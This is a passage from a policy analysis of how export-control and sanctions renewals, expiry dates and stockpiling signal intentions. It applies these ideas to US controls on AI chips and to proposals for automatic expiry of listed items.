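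Martin's *International Institutions* (2010) considers institutions both as commitments and as costly signals. A unanimous renewal works better as a signal than as a commitment, because it shows what governments want now but does not bind them to renew again.

#### Why routine renewals lose their effect

Suppose a target thinks a sender is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted. A determined sender renews 99 per cent of the time and a half-hearted one 80 per cent. After one renewal, the target should raise its estimate of the chance that the sender is determined from 50 to 55 per cent. After ten renewals the estimate is 89 per cent, and an eleventh raises it only to 91, because most half-hearted senders would have stopped by then and the target already expects another renewal.

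Renewal is more informative when it is harder to achieve. If it were so difficult that a determined sender would manage it 90 per cent of the time and a half-hearted one only 30 per cent, a single renewal would raise the estimated probability that the sender is determined from 50 to 75 per cent, about as much as five easy renewals would.

The yearly emergency notices and BIS's one-line extensions are close to the easy kind of renewal. The 2016 vote on Iran sanctions was nearly unanimous, but the penalties remained waived, so they cost Americans little at the time. A short extension can be even less informative. The two-month extension of the trade truce with China could have reflected impatience or just a full diplomatic calendar.

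#### Audience costs and waiting

Audience costs can make sanctions credible, but they can also make them hard to end. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* notes that leaders risk more politically when they lift sanctions that have strong support at home. *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, a draft paper based on survey experiments in the United States and China, found that American respondents wanted to keep existing sanctions until China delivered its promised concessions. Chinese respondents were more willing to approve of concessions if the United States lifted sanctions immediately.

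An expiry date might make a measure politically easier to end, because no leader has to sign anything. BIS seems to have ended the geospatial AI control this way without attracting much attention. That would be harder with a ban as prominent as the one on Blackwell chips.

Researchers and politicians disagree about whether expiry dates encourage targets to wait out sanctions. Lawfare argues that periodic reauthorisation gives targets a reason to cooperate, since they might otherwise conclude that sanctions will never end. Members of Congress who wanted to make the Iran Sanctions Act permanent argued the opposite. Much depends on what the target thinks will decide the renewal. A target that expects its own conduct to matter has reason to cooperate before the deadline, but one that expects an election or a quarrel between allies to decide has more reason to wait than to concede.

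Temporary relief has a similar weakness, because the easier it is to restore a control, the less the other side will give to have it lifted. Clingendael's *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025) describes this as a dilemma between reversibility and credibility. NIAC's *Barriers to Lifting US Sanctions in a Final Deal with Iran*, a memo from an advocacy group, predicted that Iran would answer renewable waivers with equally limited and reversible nuclear concessions. The US–China truce has followed that pattern, with each side suspending its controls for matching periods.

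### What stockpiles show about expectations

Companies also form views about renewal, and they sometimes reveal them by what they buy. Suppose a Chinese subsidiary can import a server today, but only because the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Buying it six months early costs $10,000 in interest, storage and lost value. Being unable to buy it later would cost the company $100,000. Early purchase makes sense if the company thinks the chance of losing access is above 10 per cent:

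$10,000 / $100,000 = 0.10

An outsider who knew these costs could infer from a large purchase that the company thought the risk was higher than that, but not how much higher. A company certain of losing access might behave the same way as one that put the chance at 20 per cent, especially if it had limited space or money.

Buyers have reason to stockpile before a permission expires, but to postpone purchases before a ban expires. A fall in orders before a ban's expiry date could therefore mean that customers expect it to lapse. Postponing is risky, though, because Congress might extend the ban.

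Stockpiles of AI chips are harder to interpret than stockpiles of rare earths. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, which discourages companies from holding them. A shortage of memory or processors can also make companies buy early, regardless of export controls. Huawei's stockpiling in 2019 was ambiguous too, because the company faced wider restrictions in addition to the expiry of the temporary licence. A better test would compare purchases of an affected product with those of a similar unaffected one, and check whether the gap widened just before each deadline and closed after renewal.

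### Proposals for automatic expiry

In 2009 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, proposed expiry dates for entries on the export control lists. It found that controls on scientific information had built up over almost six decades and still reflected the Cold War, that many did not improve security, and that some weakened American innovation. The committee addressed its recommendations to the incoming Obama administration because Congress could not agree on reform, according to FAS's *Export Controls Now Threaten National Security, Panel Says*.

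The National Academies' *Beyond 'Fortress America'* set out how the system would work:

1. Every item would leave the list at a set time each year unless officials justified keeping it. For controls that the United States imposed alone, they would have to find that removal would present "a substantial risk to national security".
2. Classified weapons would stay on the list, along with items for which the Defense Department gave a compelling reason.
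3. A new centre in the White House would monitor the process. Its director could set timetables under which an item left the list if the agency was late.
4. Anyone with an economic or governmental interest in the decision could appeal to an independent panel.

The committee admitted that the first round would be hard work. It suggested starting with the 128 categories that were on the American list but on none of the shared international lists.

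For technology that exists at several levels of performance, officials would have to adjust the threshold often. They should not control any level that was available on the open market. For example, if a Chinese company began selling a data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 6,000, BIS might have to raise its main threshold from 4,800 to at least that level. Officials could keep controlling the H200, at almost 16,000, if they could justify it.

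That example also shows that the test should account for quantity, as the 1979 Act's foreign availability rule did. A few thousand Chinese chips on the market would not replace a million American ones. Officials would also have to consider whether buyers could combine many weaker chips into a powerful system.

Deadlines for a whole list would also create practical problems. BIS could lose an important control because it was short of staff, and exporters could ship many chips before it restored the entry. Companies could appeal every year, which would bring back the lobbying that Viswanathan and Kysar describe. The staggered reviews suggested by the Archbridge Institute would ease the workload by giving groups of items different dates, but they would not stop companies from asking again.

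Some policymakers would move in the opposite direction. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-at-All-Costs Approach to Preventing PRC Access* describes a House committee's recommendation that BIS refuse all exports to China of items controlled for national security. If the main danger is that officials approve too many exports, requiring them to justify each control every year would probably make it worse. The Hinrich Foundation describes a position closer to that of the National Academies, in which officials would concentrate on the most advanced technology and review older items that rivals can already obtain, possibly removing some from control.

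The leading AI chip bills of 2025 and 2026 reverse the National Academies' idea. They lock the thresholds for a fixed period and keep them afterwards by default. This protects the controls from a president who wants to sell more chips, but it also keeps outdated thresholds in place. The RESTRICT Act reportedly has a five-year limit, which is closer to automatic expiry, but a single expiry date for the whole law would not make officials justify each threshold.

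The International Peace Institute's *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* raises the milder possibility of making a 12-month sunset clause the norm for UN measures, with governments free to choose an indefinite measure if they clearly justify it. A similar rule for chip controls would require BIS to explain at the start why a control needed no end date. BIS could also choose a cautious default for controls that did expire. For example, if officials missed the yearly review deadline for an H200-class chip, licence applications could move from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Officials would then have a reason to do the review on time, but exporters would still need a licence if the deadline passed.
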